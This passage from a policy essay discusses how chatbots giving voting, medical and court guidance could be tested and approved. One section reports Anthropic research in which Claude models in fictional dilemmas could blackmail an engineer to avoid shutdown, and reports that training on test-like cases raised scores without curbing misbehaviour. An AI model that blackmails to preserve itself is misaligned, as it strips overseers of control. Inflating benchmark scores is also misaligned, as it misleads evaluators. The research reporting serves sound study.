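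Courts could reduce this cost by sharing the work. The Free Law Project is building a Litigant Portal with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Frank (2026) explains in *A Summer of Site Visits* that litigants can follow a fixed path by pressing buttons or use an AI assistant built on the same court-provided content. Court experts can check every step of a fixed path in advance, which they can't do with generated answers. Frank also watched people at clerks' windows, because a diagram of the rules doesn't show what happens when someone arrives with the wrong form and a hearing in 20 minutes.

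### What States United wants companies to build

Companies could make some improvements without building a separate chatbot for elections. States United asks them to link directly to the state's election website every time, whatever the answer's format, and recommends a standing banner outside the generated text, like Claude's. Companies have little reason to wait for better models before adding either.

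States United also wants companies to connect their products to official candidate filings. Unlike a link alone, this would address the incomplete candidate lists in its tests. The connection depends partly on the states, since software can't reliably read a filing list published as a scanned document. States United asks election offices to write in plain language, label the data on their pages in a standard format, and keep their web addresses consistent.

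Another proposal is to rank state and local government sources above Wikipedia, which accounted for 12.3 percent of the 3,481 links in States United's main test. Official sources would make answers easier to check but might not make them more accurate, since De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and how often it was right. Finally, States United asks companies to be open about commercial reasons for changing how they present answers.

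Democracy Works joins in making the case for better answers in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026). It has an interest in the proposals because it supplies AI companies with voting data and runs TurboVote. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but someone else should check the data. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these changes leads more people to register on time.

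### Tests that doctors wrote

NOHARM, the medical test by Wu and colleagues, shows what practitioners can contribute. A panel of 29 doctors, most of them specialists, rated the possible actions. Doctors also made 1,000 variants of the 100 cases by changing details that should not affect the right treatment. Every model did worse on the variants, which suggests that a good score on one version of a case overstates how well a model handles the same problem described differently.

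The clinical search tools lost less accuracy on the variants than the general models did, and overall they beat even the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the best evidence here that building for one domain still helps when the general models are strong. Adding an instruction to be complete improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, so developers can't assume that an instruction will work equally well in every product.

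Specialised products had a narrower advantage in law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that general and legal AI products both beat lawyers on the accuracy of legal research. The legal products were ahead mainly in citing trustworthy sources. The test is more than a year old and did not cover drafting court papers, where self-represented litigants have had much trouble.

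### Labels that tell people how sure the chatbot is

Both worked examples end with the chatbot admitting what it doesn't know. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way to do this. The researchers showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most screenshots also included an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or a row of source icons.

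| Participants saw | Average rating of accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| A right answer | 3.78 |
| A wrong answer | 3.63 |
| An indicator of high confidence | 3.77 |
| An indicator of low confidence | 3.62 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the stated level of confidence changed their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Showing a chatbot's confidence therefore gives people useful information they lack if that confidence is accurate, but misleads them about as much if it isn't. Once people learned the right answer, their trust did not detectably depend on whether they had seen a confidence indicator or which kind, but it fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

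People also interpret a percentage differently. In interviews with eight AI users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. A sentence such as "I can't see whether you are already registered" is harder to misread, and the voter can learn from it what to check. The experiment did not test sentences that specific, though, and participants looking at a screenshot couldn't open the sources. It measured what they thought of the answer but not whether they would have acted on it.

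### Training to pass the test

Once a field has a respected test, developers will be tempted to train their models on questions like those in it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempt at something similar with older Claude models. The test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

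Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical problems, raised the score just as much and also improved results in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model the reasons behind good behaviour often works better than showing it examples alone.

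This research concerned ethics and used models that Anthropic has since replaced, so it doesn't show how training would affect answers about voting or medicine. It is still a reason to be suspicious of a chatbot that does well only on a published test. Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training for some narrow problems, and registration deadlines may be one, because the states and ways to register are limited in number. Symptoms come in too many combinations to list, so a health chatbot needs to learn why a sudden headache is dangerous and apply the same reasoning to cases nobody wrote down.

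Testers can check for memorisation by keeping some questions secret, as Wu and colleagues did. When they deliberately trained two models on the public NOHARM cases, both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the secret ones. None of the models in their main comparison showed this pattern, so memorisation probably did not inflate their scores.

### What a better chatbot would leave unsolved

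A company may add a banner, a data connection and careful instructions to its own app, while another business uses the same model without them. Anthropic made a similar point about the October voting test. But the consumer product doesn't always do better. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into medical AI products by hand, the products scored lower than the developer interface in every available comparison, although the tests took place at different times. Results from one interface therefore don't establish how well the other performs.

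Accuracy doesn't make a conversation with a chatbot privileged either. AVA, the court's chatbot, is not a lawyer, and the court keeps a transcript of what people ask it. The court sensibly tells users not to enter personal or financial information, but this limits how closely AVA can fit an answer to their situation. Someone who wants to discuss a weakness in their case should not do so with a chatbot run by the court that may hear the case.

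A specialised chatbot also does not take on a professional's responsibility. AVA's users, for example, have agreed to use a tool that comes with instructions to check its answers.

Official data can't determine whom someone should vote for. In the week that Anthropic studied before the midterms, direct requests for that advice made up only about 0.01 percent of Claude's American conversations, or roughly one in fifty of those about elections. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. The positions a chatbot mentions first can influence them too, so a rule against recommending candidates would not remove the Dutch regulator's concern.

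### Who should set the standard

The office that administers a rule is the best judge of the right answer to a question about it. For voting logistics, that means state and local election officials. Each state should not have to design its own test. States could agree on shared questions and a grading method, and each could supply its own answers. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former officials when they wrote their questions.

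Courts already have a national body that could assess their chatbots. The National Center for State Courts has published a guide to building court chatbots, in which it urges courts to plan them well and support them adequately, according to SJI's *NCSC Offers Guidance About Using Court Chatbots to Expand Access to Justice*. But the Center funded AVA's early development, so it shouldn't be the only judge of how well AVA works. The Alaska Court System says outside organisations may audit AVA's answers and publish a report, which would be better.

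In medicine, doctors should decide which errors are dangerous, but they are poor stand-ins for patients, so a standard for the public also needs trials in which ordinary people describe their own symptoms and decide what to do. In law, lawyers would have to share the job of setting the standard with legal aid workers and court helpers, because lawyers have a financial interest in how much of their work a chatbot may do.

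Companies should see the failures so that they can fix them, but they should not choose the questions or announce that they have passed. No one is the obvious choice to set standards for voting advice, because governments have a stake in the result.

### From "avoid" to a dated approval

Instead of issuing a general warning, an institution could approve a chatbot for certain questions until a fixed date. A state election office might announce in September that it had tested the free ChatGPT app, in English and Spanish, on registration, polling places and voting by mail. It would publish the number of errors and say that the approval excluded questions about candidates and would expire after the November election. Voters could still use another chatbot but would know that the office had not tested it.

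The test has to be large enough to support the approval. To show with reasonable confidence that a chatbot's error rate is below 1 percent, the office would need about 300 independent answers without a mistake. At three minutes per answer, grading would take 15 hours for each product in each language. A county might struggle to find the time, but a state could manage it, and states could save some of the preparation by sharing questions.

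The pass mark should depend on what people would otherwise use. An approved chatbot could be a little less accurate than the official website if it helped people who would never find the right page. But the office should refuse to approve any chatbot that repeatedly makes an error that would cause someone to miss a deadline, however good its average score. It should also count dangerous omissions as errors.

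Companies can change a model at any time, so the office would also need a short list of questions to ask it every week, much like AVA's 16. If the chatbot failed one, staff could suspend the approval and repeat the full test. They would have to announce the suspension as widely as the approval, because a voter who read in September that a chatbot was reliable might still be relying on it in November.

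Officials who do not want to appear to endorse a company could publish the results for every product they tested without calling any of them "approved". Voters would have to do more of the comparing themselves, but they would still learn more than from a warning that treats all chatbots alike.
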